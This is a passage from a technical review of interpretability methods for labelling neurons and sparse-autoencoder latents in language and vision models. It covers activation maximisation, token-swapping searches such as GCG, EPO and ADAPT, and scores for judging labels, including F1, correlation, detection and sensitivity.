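The size of the gap in activation is less informative than it looks. Each input contained only one word, so the test could not detect neurons that respond to phrases, and longer real texts might well have scored above 1.28. The neurons tested may also have no meaning of their own, like the coordinates of the residual stream, because they were outputs of the last linear step in each layer.

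Groups of neurons gave more readable results. For each of 100 words, Baeumel and colleagues selected the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's highest activation on any word, and optimised an input for the whole group. The word nearest to the result was never the original word with 10 neurons, but it was in 48% of cases with 100 neurons and 67% with 250. For "hilltop", the nearest words were "hilltop", "rooftop" and "horizon".

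They conclude that BERT may encode words in groups of 250 to 450 neurons. That is possible, but there is a simpler explanation. They chose each group because a particular word activated it, and the more neurons an input has to activate at once, the fewer inputs unlike that word can do so. The successful reconstruction of whole layers fits the same explanation. In either case, the experiment shows that activation maximisation can recover a word in BERT if the target is specific enough.

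### Readable strings are rare

Even if a search could try every string of real tokens, and so needed no snapping, the best string would probably still be gibberish, because the objective f(x) doesn't reward readable text.

A rough count shows that the best string is unlikely to be fluent by chance. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) used the language model Pythia 12B to measure the fluency of 12-token excerpts from a corpus. The average cross-entropy was 3.7 per token, with a standard deviation of 1.1. They treat anything below about 6, roughly two standard deviations above the average, as ordinary text.

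A 12-token string with an average cross-entropy of 6 nats per token has a probability of e⁻⁷² under the model. The probabilities of all 12-token strings add up to 1, so at most e⁷² of them, or about 2 × 10³¹, can be this fluent. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10⁵⁶ strings of this length, so at most about one in 10²⁵ is fluent even by this lenient standard.

Rarity matters because many units don't respond most strongly to fluent text. The food unit in Imaginet responded more to a list of foods than to a phrase with "a" and "and" in it. Each of those small words takes up a place where another food word could raise the activation. Fluent text needs many words that don't raise a particular unit's activation, and a search for the highest activation will replace them.

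Some of the gibberish is also filler. *Evil twins are not that evil* examines unreadable prompts optimised to make language models produce particular outputs. The last token was often intelligible and had a strong effect. A small but consistent share of the earlier tokens could be removed without changing the result, probably because the search had to fill a fixed number of token positions. A labeller can check for filler by deleting one token at a time and measuring the activation. The tokens that affect the activation may have a clear theme even if the whole string doesn't.

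Unreadable text is not always useless. Cardoso and colleagues found that strings with very high activations were often interpretable. Penalising unlikely text is the natural counterpart of penalising implausible images, but it also restricts the search.

### Some neurons have no short description

A polysemantic neuron may give a confusing string even if the search works well. Thompson and colleagues examined a neuron in the third layer of Pythia 12B with a method that searches real tokens and rewards fluency. The neuron seemed to respond to words for components, such as "nodal" and "modules", to numbered list items such as "1:", and to the word "depending". The strings produced by the search activated the neuron more than any text in their corpus did, but they still found its behaviour hard to decipher, even at the highest activations.

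If a neuron responds to several things and adds up their effects, the string that activates it most may contain all of them. The string will look like random words, but each word may be there for a reason, and the problem is then that we are trying to give the neuron a single label.

The real texts that activate a neuron most strongly can help show whether the search or the neuron is responsible for a meaningless string. If these texts have a clear theme and the optimised string doesn't, the search has probably failed or filled the string with irrelevant tokens. If the texts have no theme either, the neuron may not have a meaning that can be stated briefly.

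### Do inputs that match no word reveal what a neuron encodes?

Baeumel and colleagues call their optimised vectors "maximally faithful" interpretations of the neurons. They argue that words reach only about 3% of what a neuron can do, so a label based on words misses most of what the neuron encodes. They also criticise the Gumbel-softmax because it forces the search to end at real words, even if the best input doesn't correspond to any.

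One objection is that BERT never receives these inputs. Every text reaches its first layer as a sequence of vocabulary embeddings, with fixed vectors added for position and segment. An activation that no text can produce has no effect on what BERT does with text. In the two-token example, the unit scores only 2 or 3, so a label that lists the score for each token is complete, even though 3 is only about 7% of the optimum of 42.4.

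Training also gives a network no reason to behave sensibly on inputs far from the vocabulary. According to *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025), the space between token embeddings is probably jagged, so a point between two words need not have a meaning between theirs. Baeumel and colleagues accept that their vectors may be adversarial inputs, like the speckled images that an unconstrained search produces. In early experiments, penalties that pulled the vectors towards words seemed to make them easier to interpret.

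However, a vector can be far from every word and still carry a precise meaning for the model. In *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) trained a single linear layer to turn recorded speech into vectors that replace token embeddings in Gemma 2 2B. The language model had been trained only on text, and they left it unchanged. The median cosine similarity between the speech vectors and their nearest token embeddings was 0.12 to 0.135, and no similarity exceeded 0.189. The model could still transcribe the speech, getting about 3% of words wrong with one speech encoder and 4.5% with another.

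Vectors that are close to tokens can also fail. When Kielian and colleagues moved speech vectors into a second language model, its transcriptions were unusable even with some methods that placed the vectors about as close to tokens as real tokens are to each other.

A low cosine therefore does not prove that an optimised vector is meaningless. But the speech vectors came from training on 960 hours of recordings, with a penalty for every wrong word, while a vector optimised for one neuron only has to raise that neuron's activation. The success of the speech vectors is therefore weak evidence that the optimised vector means anything. Their success still matters for models that take in images or sound as well as text. Those models receive vectors that match no word in normal use, so a complete label for one of their units would have to cover such inputs.

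The two-token example also suggests that Baeumel and colleagues are partly right. The optimum (21.2, 21.2) is a multiple of the unit's weights, so it contains everything needed to rank any list of words by activation. Replacing the vector with the word it points at discards this information. For a unit deep in BERT, the optimum might still contain information about how the unit ranks real words, but a single nearest word is a poor test of this. A better test would be to rank the whole vocabulary by similarity to the optimum and compare that order with the words' actual activations.

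Even a good result would be a vector that the labeller still had to put into words. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) reports that no existing method translates soft prompts into natural language reliably and fluently. In *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues found that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language, and they warn that comparing them directly with words may mislead.

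An optimised vector can at most suggest ideas for a label that has to predict how a unit responds to text. A string of real tokens is better evidence, even if it is unreadable, because the model can receive it as input and anyone can check the activation. Such a string is still an unusual input. According to the research page *Intriguing properties of language models*, a small number of a model's activations are enough to tell optimised prompts from natural ones. Later methods nevertheless search over real tokens from the start, so they don't need to snap vectors to tokens.

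## Searching over real tokens for text that excites a unit

Most searches over real tokens change one token at a time. The resulting strings are often unreadable, but they may still show a labeller what the unit responds to.

### Swapping one token at a time

Pythia 12B has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a string of 12 tokens has about 600,000 neighbours that differ from it in a single token. Running the model on all of them at every step would take far too long. Gradient-guided token swapping, which most papers call Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), runs only some of the more promising ones:

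1. Write each token as a one-hot vector, as in the Gumbel-softmax method, and compute the gradient of the activation with respect to every entry. One gradient calculation covers all 600,000 swaps.
2. At each position, list the tokens with the highest gradients, for example the top 512. The gradient is an estimate of how much each token would contribute to the activation at that position.
3. Make a few dozen copies of the string. In each copy, pick a random position and replace its token with a random one from that position's list.
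4. Run the model on the copies, keep the one with the highest activation and start again from there.

Step 4 is necessary because the gradient's estimate can be wrong. If g is the gradient with respect to the embedding at some position, the estimated gain from a swap is (new embedding − old embedding) · g. For example, the earlier unit's activation is the smaller of the input's two coordinates, and the tokens are C = (4, 0), D = (0, 4) and H = (1.5, 1.5). If the search starts from C, the second coordinate is the smaller, so g = (0, 1). The estimated gain is 4 for D and 1.5 for H. When the model runs on both, D gives an activation of 0 and H gives 1.5, so the search keeps H. H is the best of the three tokens, but a search over mixtures would drop it. Longer lists are better because a list containing only D would have missed H.

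### Adding a penalty for unlikely text

Thompson and colleagues extended token swapping to favour fluent text. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximises

L(t) = f(t) − λC(t)

where C(t) is the average cross-entropy of the tokens in string t, each predicted from the tokens before it. With λ = 0 and a single string, EPO is the same as plain token swapping.

λ is hard to choose in advance because the best value depends on the unit and on how fluent the text has to be for a reader. EPO therefore works on eight strings at once, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. The table below shows three strings it found for a neuron in layer 12 of Pythia 12B, with their scores at three of those values.

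| String | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 0.37 | Score, λ = 0.72 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KESTON has not escaped entirely un | 4.61 | 4.05 | 4.21 | 3.11 | 1.70 |
| TeV. Yet our own modest sum was not entirely escaped un | 6.00 | 6.46 | 5.35 | 3.61 | 1.35 |
| WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un | 6.78 | 9.59 | 5.82 | 3.23 | −0.12 |

The last string scores best at λ = 0.1, the middle one at 0.37 and the first at 0.72. All three contain "not", "escaped" and "entirely" and end in "un", so the neuron may respond to text that is about to continue with "unscathed". The words shared by strings of different fluency are a better clue to what the neuron responds to than any one string.

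In each round, EPO makes 32 variants of each string and then, for every λ, keeps the variant with the best score out of all 256. A string found with one λ can therefore replace the string kept for another. Every 30 rounds, EPO restarts from a single string, the best one for a randomly chosen λ. Without restarts, the search often gets stuck. For example, an important word may consist of two tokens, and adding either token alone may make the text less fluent without raising the activation, so the search is unlikely to keep one token long enough to add the other.

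Restricting the search to fluent text can greatly reduce the activation it achieves. For a neuron in layer 2, the highest activation from a string with a perplexity below 100 was 2.59. The highest from any string was 6.71, but that string had a perplexity of more than 150,000.

To find out which tokens in a string matter, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements at each position and recorded the largest drop in activation. Only tokens near the end mattered for the layer 2 neuron, while earlier tokens also mattered for a neuron in layer 17. A labeller can use this test to decide which parts of an unreadable string to ignore.

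### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues studied one neuron, in layer 10 of Pythia 12B, in more detail. They ran EPO on it 60 times from different random strings. Among the results with an activation above 5, nearly all contained a phrase that introduces an example:

| End of the string | Activation | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a specific frequency, so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 |
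| the previous price (ie example, if | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| Select Correspond with Source (For exampl, | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| link to a topic, for EX'd example | 8.85 | 7.25 |
| apart used number (so for example | 10.13 | 7.68 |
| reported alterations (* ejemplo | 7.64 | 9.66 |

The first string is about as fluent as ordinary text, which has an average cross-entropy of 3.7 at this length. The others broaden the label by showing that the neuron also responds to misspellings, including "Exsample" and "exmaple", and to the Spanish word for "example". Several strings combine two or more phrases, such as "ie" and "example", which suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from each. Such combinations are rare in real text, so a corpus would be unlikely to reveal this.

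The highest activation in a run varied widely, from 2.4 to 10.2. Counting only strings with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. Many unrelated strings activate the neuron up to about 5, so someone who had made only the run that peaked at 2.4 might have labelled the neuron after something unrelated to examples. It is therefore worth repeating the search from several starting strings and stating the range of activations that the label covers. Here the label could be "phrases that introduce an example, for activations above 5".

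EPO also found strings with a cross-entropy of about 4 that activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than any text in 500 million tokens of the Pile.

A strong activation doesn't show that a unit is meaningful, though. Thompson and colleagues also ran EPO on 50 random directions in each of seven layers, and it found strings further along these directions than any text in 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they counted only strings with a cross-entropy below 6, text from the Pile reached slightly further than EPO's strings.

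### Rewriting the text during the search

SAE latents may be easier targets than neurons, because fewer of them respond to several unrelated things. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested search methods on 102 latents of Gemma 2 2B, chosen to vary in how often they fire, how many different words activate them and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages.

They also extended EPO in two ways that can change several tokens at once, which helps when no single swap would be an improvement. In EPO-Assist, OpenAI's GPT-4o writes more natural variations of the current strings every 50 rounds, and EPO then improves them further. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, along with a random selection of the others. A second language model, LLaDA, which can use the text on both sides of a gap, fills in the rest.

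Graham and colleagues compared the highest activation that each method reached, counting only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9:

| Method | Beats the corpus examples (% of latents) | Beats standard EPO (% of latents) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EPO-Inpainting | 97 | 60 |
| EPO-Assist | 95 | 57 |
| Standard EPO | 95 | – |
| Plain token swapping | 69 | 6 |
| GPT-4o alone | 17 | 3 |

It is uncertain whether the two extensions improve on standard EPO. The 95% confidence interval is 50.5 to 69.6% for EPO-Inpainting, and the interval for EPO-Assist includes 50%. Plain token swapping was at a disadvantage because most of its strings were outside the permitted cross-entropy range. That range is generous, as it allows a cross-entropy of 9. Thompson and colleagues used a limit of about 6 for ordinary text, although the two studies used different models and lengths.

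GPT-4o did badly on its own even though it was given each latent's top examples and its description on Neuronpedia. EPO found that one latent with a misleading description fires mostly on the number "1", which GPT-4o missed. The top examples for another latent suggested recent celebrities, but EPO reached higher activations with famous people from the past, so the label should be broader.

The EPO methods gained most on latents that respond to many different words. This makes sense, because if only one word activates a latent, a corpus that contains the word leaves little more to find.

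### ADAPT: a better start and more varied swaps

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT for latents on which token swapping fails. If a latent fires on a single word, most swaps bring the search no closer to that word. ADAPT therefore starts with a beam search, which builds texts from single tokens by repeatedly adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability and keeping the texts that activate the latent most.

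ADAPT inserts tokens in the middle of the text as well as adding them at the end, because it measures the activation at the last token. If it added tokens only at the end, the search for a latent that fires only on the word "foo" would keep adding "foo", even though a better context before a single "foo" might raise the activation more.

ADAPT then improves ten strings over 25 rounds. In about half of the rounds it chooses replacement tokens by gradient, and in the others it draws them from the model's predictions. The strings are divided into three groups, and each group always keeps its two best, so minor variations of one string can't fill the set. ADAPT also has a fluency penalty, which starts weak and grows during the search. The penalty can exempt strings whose cross-entropy is below a chosen limit.

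Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with three other methods on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, ignoring fluency. ADAPT reached a higher activation than plain token swapping on 70.4% of the latents, EPO on 78.6% and beam search alone on 84.0%. Plain swapping did better than beam search in early layers but slightly worse in the last ones. The two methods often failed on different latents, which helps to explain why combining them works.

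EPO beat plain swapping on only 36.8% of these latents, compared with 92.4% in *ContextBench*. The two studies measured different things. Graham and colleagues excluded unlikely text, which ruled out most of the strings from plain swapping. Cardoso and colleagues accepted any text and gave plain swapping six independent strings, while EPO also had to optimise for fluency. They also gave EPO at most an eighth as many candidates as Thompson and colleagues did. The result is good evidence that ADAPT finds high activations on a small budget, but weaker evidence about what EPO can do with a larger one.

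ADAPT can also search for text that activates two latents at once. Adding up the two activations would allow one latent to dominate, so Cardoso and colleagues used a measure that rewards balance:

(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

Activations of 20 and 0 score 20 on this measure, while 10 and 10 score 10,240. For a latent about Marvel films and another about magnets, the search found a string containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. The search doesn't work for every pair, since two latents that each fire on a different single token can't both be highly active at the same position.

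### Why token swapping is unreliable

Cardoso and colleagues tested how well the gradient predicts which token swaps will help. They took strings from earlier searches on 50 latents and tried 64 swaps ranked highly by the gradient and 64 ranked highly by the model's own predictions. Among the gradient's 64, the top-ranked swaps were hardly more likely than the others to raise the activation, but when they did, the gains were often much larger.

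The gradient also gave many good swaps a low rank. Some tokens drawn from the model's predictions raised the activation despite being near the bottom of the gradient's ranking, and most of these were punctuation and formatting tokens. A search using only the gradient would rarely try them, which supports ADAPT's use of both sources.

The result also depends on chance and on the starting text. On 50 latents, most of them difficult, Cardoso and colleagues ran plain token swapping three times from a text written by a language model and three times from random tokens. The median gap between the highest and lowest activations reached from the same start was 0.20 times the activation of the best corpus example. The written text led to a higher activation than the random tokens in 62% of comparisons. However, the two had been the most and least successful of six starting texts in an earlier test,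 so another written text might have a smaller advantage.

### Does fluent text help the labeller?

A fluency penalty might help the search reach a higher activation by steering it away from unproductive gibberish, or it might make the final string easier to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues tested both ideas.

They first added penalties of four strengths, with λ between 0.3 and 9, to plain token swapping. Stronger penalties lowered activations across the whole set of 50 difficult latents, so there was no sign that fluency helps the search.

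Three raters, including one of the study's authors, then judged strings for the 50 difficult latents and for 10 others on which a search had exceeded the best corpus example's activation. For each latent, the raters saw an explanation, the top corpus examples and three strings in random order: one from plain swapping, one from plain swapping with λ = 1 and one from ADAPT. They rated each string from 1, for no discernible pattern, to 5, for an obvious pattern that matches the examples.

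The penalty made no significant difference to the ratings. A string's activation was a much better guide to its rating, with a correlation of 0.645 for plain swapping without the penalty. When a string activated the unit more strongly than the best corpus example, the raters could nearly always see the pattern, even though nothing had encouraged fluency. The relationship was less clear at lower activations. ADAPT's strings received significantly higher ratings than those from either version of plain swapping.

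The test is weaker evidence about writing a label from scratch, since the raters already knew what each latent was supposed to respond to, and recognising a pattern is easier than discovering one. The scale partly allows for this, as a string whose pattern is understandable only with the explanation gets a 3. The ten latents added because a search had succeeded may also have strengthened the correlation. Fluency may still help in some form, because the raters saw only one strength of penalty and ADAPT itself uses a penalty late in the search.

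Even so, the result shows that gibberish can be informative. The tokens in an unreadable string are still words and word pieces, unlike the speckle in optimised images, and for many latents a few of them are enough to show the theme.

### Training a model to write the text

A more recent approach trains a language model to produce activating text directly. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* describes training a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to take a direction as input and write text that activates it. The copy first learned from existing pairs of directions and texts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it when its text produced activations in the original model that pointed in the requested direction.

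The reward had no term for fluency, but the writer started out as a language model and its text stayed fluent. When its task was to match the activations of real passages, a different language model assigned slightly higher probability to its texts than it assigned to the passages.

The writer was tested on 512 SAE latents that were not in its training data, and the best of eight texts for each latent activated 89% of them. About 30% reached a higher activation than they did anywhere in a corpus of 10 million tokens. The writer did worst on rare latents and those that depend on position. It failed to activate 29% of latents related to lists and tables, compared with 0.1% of those related to topics.

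Fluent, strongly activating text did not lead to better labels. Labels based on the writer's texts had a recall of 38%, against 71% for those based on corpus examples. The labels from the writer's texts were better at excluding texts that do not activate the latent, but they were too narrow, probably because the writer's texts for a latent resembled each other. Choosing more varied texts from the writer's output did not close the gap in recall.

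In the same study, token swapping did worse than a corpus search at finding text whose activations match a whole vector of 5,120 numbers, taken from a real passage. On 64 such vectors, the average cosine similarity was 0.39 for plain swapping, 0.40 for EPO, 0.56 for the best text in the corpus and 0.75 for a single text from the trained writer. Plain swapping and EPO were optimising a slightly different score, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Matching a whole vector is also harder than raising one latent's activation, for which a few well-chosen words can be enough.

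### When to trust an unreadable string

Optimised text is usually disfluent, even with a penalty for disfluency. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (Saini, Tang and Liu, 2026) used EPO to find prompts that change a model's behaviour, and the most effective ones were often fragmented, multilingual or incoherent. Starting from a short readable phrase made the results more fluent without much loss of effect. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) searched for prompts that lead to a given answer. Rewarding probable text did not make the prompts found by token swapping fluent, but sampling prompts in proportion to their probability given the answer did much better.

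It is no longer safe to assume that a disfluent string is meaningless, because a string that activates an SAE latent very strongly often shows the pattern the latent responds to. The best evidence comes from one small model, Gemma 2 2B, and the finding may not hold for other models. High activation is also a less reliable guide for neurons. The "example" neuron had a clear theme above an activation of 5, but the layer 3 neuron discussed earlier, from the same model, did not.

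Before reading a string, a labeller should therefore divide its activation by the highest activation in the corpus. If the ratio is above 1, the string is worth studying, and the labeller should then write ordinary sentences with the suspected pattern and check that they activate the latent too. If the ratio is well below 1, the search has probably failed, and any theme in the string may be accidental. Without a corpus scan, several runs from different starting texts can serve as a rough substitute. A theme that appears only in the weakest run shouldn't become the label.

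## Scoring a label against the unit's behaviour

Imagine that a unit's 20 top-activating tokens are all names of months, so a labeller calls it "month names". In a corpus of a million tokens, the unit fires on 2,000. Only 600 of these are months, and the corpus contains 10,000 months in all. (These numbers are invented.)

The label fits every top example, but its recall, the share of the unit's firings that it covers, is just 600/2,000 = 30%. Its precision, the share of months on which the unit fires, is 600/10,000 = 6%. The unit might instead respond to deadlines in contracts, for example, which often include a month.

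Perhaps the most common way to test a label is to show people the top examples and ask whether the label describes them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, and only for the strongest activations. Making a label broader can never lower its score on such a test, so the label "words" would get a perfect score for the month unit.

### Scores that combine recall and precision

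Precision alone is no better, because a label that is too narrow, such as "dog" for a unit that fires on all dogs and cats, can have perfect precision. Two common scores are low whenever either recall or precision is low. One is IoU, the overlap score from Network Dissection, here counting inputs instead of pixels. The other is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

"Month names" has an F1 of 0.10 and an IoU of 600/(2,000 + 10,000 − 600) ≈ 0.05. A label can also be scored by the correlation, over all inputs, between the unit's activation and whether the input fits the label. Correlation takes account of how strongly the unit fires, so it requires no threshold for "firing".

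Oikarinen and colleagues ran two simple checks on 18 scores. They represented a correct label as a list of the inputs that fit it. In the first check, they deleted a random half of the list, as if the label were too narrow. In the second, they added random inputs to the full list until it was twice as long, as if the label were too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases.

The table below applies these checks to an invented unit that fires on 1% of inputs, and adds the month label for comparison. It treats every activation as on or off. AUC is the probability that the label ranks a random activating input above a random non-activating one, with ties counting as half.

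| Score | Correct label | Half the list missing | List twice as long | "Month names" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.989 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.75 | 0.995 | 0.65 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

Accuracy is useless for rare units. A label that fits no inputs would have an accuracy of 0.998 for the month unit. AUC hardly changes when a label is twice as broad as it should be, because the extra inputs are a tiny share of all those on which the unit is silent. For a unit that fires on 0.1% of inputs, AUC would fall only from 1 to 0.9995, and the average SAE latent can fire even less often.

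Five scores passed both checks on real units from vision and language models: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. Oikarinen and colleagues then tested the scores on units whose correct labels are known, such as output neurons, and measured how consistently the correct labels scored higher than wrong ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.77 for AUC and 0.67 for recall.

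A combined score doesn't show a labeller what to change, so recall and precision are worth reporting too. A label with low recall should be broader, and one with low precision should be narrower. Both are low for "month names", which suggests writing a new label from scratch.

### Simulation depends on which texts are in the sample

The simulation method of Bills and colleagues also uses correlation, in this case between predicted and real activations. Correlation passes both checks when the test inputs are a random sample of the corpus. But researchers have often run simulation on a set of inputs that is half top examples and half random ones, and correlation then fails the check for labels that are too broad.

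If a test of the month unit's label uses the unit's 25 strongest tokens and 25 random ones, then about three quarters of the time no random token is a month or makes the unit fire, so the label makes no mistakes.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels, written by GPT-4, had simulation scores of at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron fired on those words and phrases. To measure recall, they searched a corpus for text that activates the neuron and checked whether it fitted the label. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Among these 300 neurons,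 the simulation score did not predict F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

These results cover neurons in older models and an early labelling method, so they are weak evidence of how good labels are today. The sampling problem still applies to any test that uses only top-activating and random texts.

Huang and colleagues also found that many labels were too vague to score properly. For example, it is unclear whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" predicts that the neuron fires on question marks. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. Two careful people could measure very different precision for the same label.

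### Detection against random and hard negatives

Detection, the sorting test that Paulo and colleagues used, is simpler than simulation. The scorer, usually a language model, only judges whether a text activates the unit. In a variant called fuzzing, the scorer judges whether one marked token activates it. Most tests use about as many activating texts as non-activating ones. If the activating texts come from the whole activation range, detection is a reasonable test of recall.

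The test of precision is much weaker if the silent texts are random. With 50 activating tokens and 50 random silent ones, the month unit's test would include about 15 months among the activating tokens and, on average, 0.5 among the silent ones. The unit would fire on about 97% of the months in the test, although it fires on only 6% of the months in the corpus.

Hard negatives are texts that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the unit. If half of the non-activating tokens in the month test were months, the label's AUC would fall from 0.65 to 0.40, below the 0.50 expected from guessing.

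*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026, measured how much hard negatives matter for real latents. For 100 random latents in each of eight language models, one model wrote the labels and another used them to predict whether the latent fires at a given token. The hard negatives were texts on which the latent is silent but a latent with a similar direction fires. With Qwen2.5-32B writing the labels and Mistral Small testing them, average AUC was between 0.72 and 0.83 with random negatives and between 0.64 and 0.71 with hard ones. Results were similar when the two models swapped roles. Many labels evidently identified the general subject but did not distinguish the latent from others with similar directions.

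Hard negatives are deliberately unrepresentative, so a score based on them doesn't estimate precision in ordinary text. For a label like "month names", precision is easy to measure directly by counting how many of 200 months from the corpus activate the unit, which here would be about 12. If a keyword search can't find inputs that fit the label, a language model can look for them, although this takes longer for rare concepts.

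### Testing a label on newly written inputs

Researchers can also generate inputs that fit the label. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) did this for image networks by giving a label to an image generator, running the network on the resulting pictures and comparing the unit's activations with those on a control set of photographs. They checked the method on output neurons, where correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 and random labels 0.44 to 0.49.

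This check shows that the test can reject a completely wrong label, but a label that is too narrow is harder to catch. If a unit fires on all cats, pictures of black cats will activate it strongly, so the label "black cat" will score well. Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests on generated inputs generally have this weakness, because the inputs cover only what the label mentions and the tests miss whatever else activates the unit.

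Detection and generation can give their highest scores to different labels for the same latent. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) compares the label that scored best on detection with the one whose generated texts most often activated the latent. The best labels on detection were broad, such as "technical explanations" or "code syntax and structure". The best on generation were specific topics within those categories, such as the history of the Windows operating system. The paper deliberately shows the latents with the largest differences between the two tests, so the difference is probably smaller for most latents. A label that scores well on both tests is less likely to be too broad or too narrow.

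A latent can also fail a generation test when its label is accurate. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated this case from a bad label by testing latents without labels. They showed 15 excerpts that activate a latent to GPT-4.1-mini and had it write ten similar texts. They call the share of these texts that activate the latent its sensitivity.

In a test of 2,061 latents from a very large autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, most had high sensitivity, but some did not, even among those that seemed easy to interpret. Of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth.

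The new texts might have failed to activate the latents because they didn't match the pattern. To check this, human judges compared some of the failed texts with real excerpts that activated the latent. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the real excerpts, and 83% of a control group of new texts that did activate the latent. So the latents did fail to activate on text that people would expect to activate them.

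One known cause of low sensitivity is that a more specific latent fires instead. A latent for mathematics, for example, may fail to fire on algebra because a separate algebra latent fires there. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity was lower in autoencoders with more latents. Their figures may understate the number of insensitive latents, since they excluded 79% of the latents they sampled because those latents fired too rarely or did not fire reliably on shortened excerpts.

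Low sensitivity means that the natural description has low precision and that there may be no better wording. Publishing the label with its measured precision, for example "requests for medical advice (fires on about 40% of them)", is more honest than inventing a narrower category that happens to fit the examples.

### Human ratings over the whole activation range

Calculating correlation over all inputs requires knowing which inputs fit the label. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate that having crowd workers check one label against 50,000 images would cost about $600. They reduced this to $2.16, so they could afford to compare five labelling methods on 100 neurons in each of two image networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

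Most of the savings came from importance sampling. If a label is "snowmobile", a random sample of 180 images may contain no snowmobiles. The researchers used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text matches an image, to choose images that were likely to affect the correlation most, such as those that probably show a snowmobile and strongly activate the neuron. To correct for this, they gave these images less weight, so an image that was ten times as likely to be chosen as in a random draw counts a tenth as much.

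The other savings came from the way they combined ratings. Crowd workers were wrong about 23% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. Suppose that 5% of images fit a label and two out of three workers say that a particular image does. A majority vote would accept the image. But with so many errors, the probability that it fits is only

(0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23) / (0.05 × 0.77² × 0.23 + 0.95 × 0.23² × 0.77) ≈ 0.15

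If all three say yes, the probability is about 0.66. The study used these probabilities in place of votes. A second version of the calculation took each image's starting probability from SigLIP instead of using 5% for every image.

The best method was the linear explanations of Oikarinen and Weng, which normally describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. In this comparison, each explanation could contain only one concept, taken from a fixed list. Two of the other methods, MAIA and DnD, use language models to write labels freely, based mainly on images that strongly activate the neuron. These are the average correlations across both networks:

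| Labelling method | Starting probability of 5% | Starting probability from SigLIP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear explanations, one concept | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| INVERT, the AUC search by Bykov and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| MAIA | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| DnD | 0.09 | 0.10 |

An earlier round of the study, with 90 images per neuron instead of 180 and two raters instead of three, gave similar results. Across both versions of the calculation, linear explanations averaged 0.19 and the two language-model methods about 0.12 each.

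*Beyond Top Activations* gives two reasons why the more sophisticated methods did worse. Linear explanations were the only ones fitted to the neuron's whole activation range, while labels based on top images tended to be too specific. The language models were also inconsistent, writing some excellent labels and some very poor ones.

The lead for linear explanations is less certain than the right-hand column suggests. SigLIP also supplied the concept estimates used to write those explanations, so using it again in the scoring may favour them. With the 5% starting probability, the lead of linear explanations over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant in either network, though they still did significantly better than both language-model methods.

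Even the best result, a correlation of 0.21, means that the label accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Labels score poorly partly because a single concept can't describe a polysemantic neuron. In an automated test on the ResNet, allowing several concepts per neuron raised the score of linear explanations from 0.24 to 0.38.

The study covered only neurons in late layers of two networks trained on the same photographs. Its researchers expect that language-model methods might do better on SAE latents, because these tend to have fewer meanings and their top examples therefore describe them better. This seems plausible, although Paulo and colleagues found in language-model experiments that labels for SAE latents also improved on average when the explainer saw weaker activations.

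### When a score is low

A low score may mean that the label is wrong, that the unit has no describable pattern, or that the scorer made mistakes. Kim and colleagues warn that most automated scores don't distinguish between these causes. They also point out that language models usually both write and grade the labels, so errors that the labelling and grading models share may go unnoticed.

The November 2026 results include label scores for the 100 latents in GPT-2 whose removal did the most damage. When Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral tested them, the average AUC against random negatives was 0.47. When Mistral wrote the labels and Qwen tested them, the average was 0.67. One could therefore call the same latents uninterpretable or fairly interpretable, depending on which model did which job.

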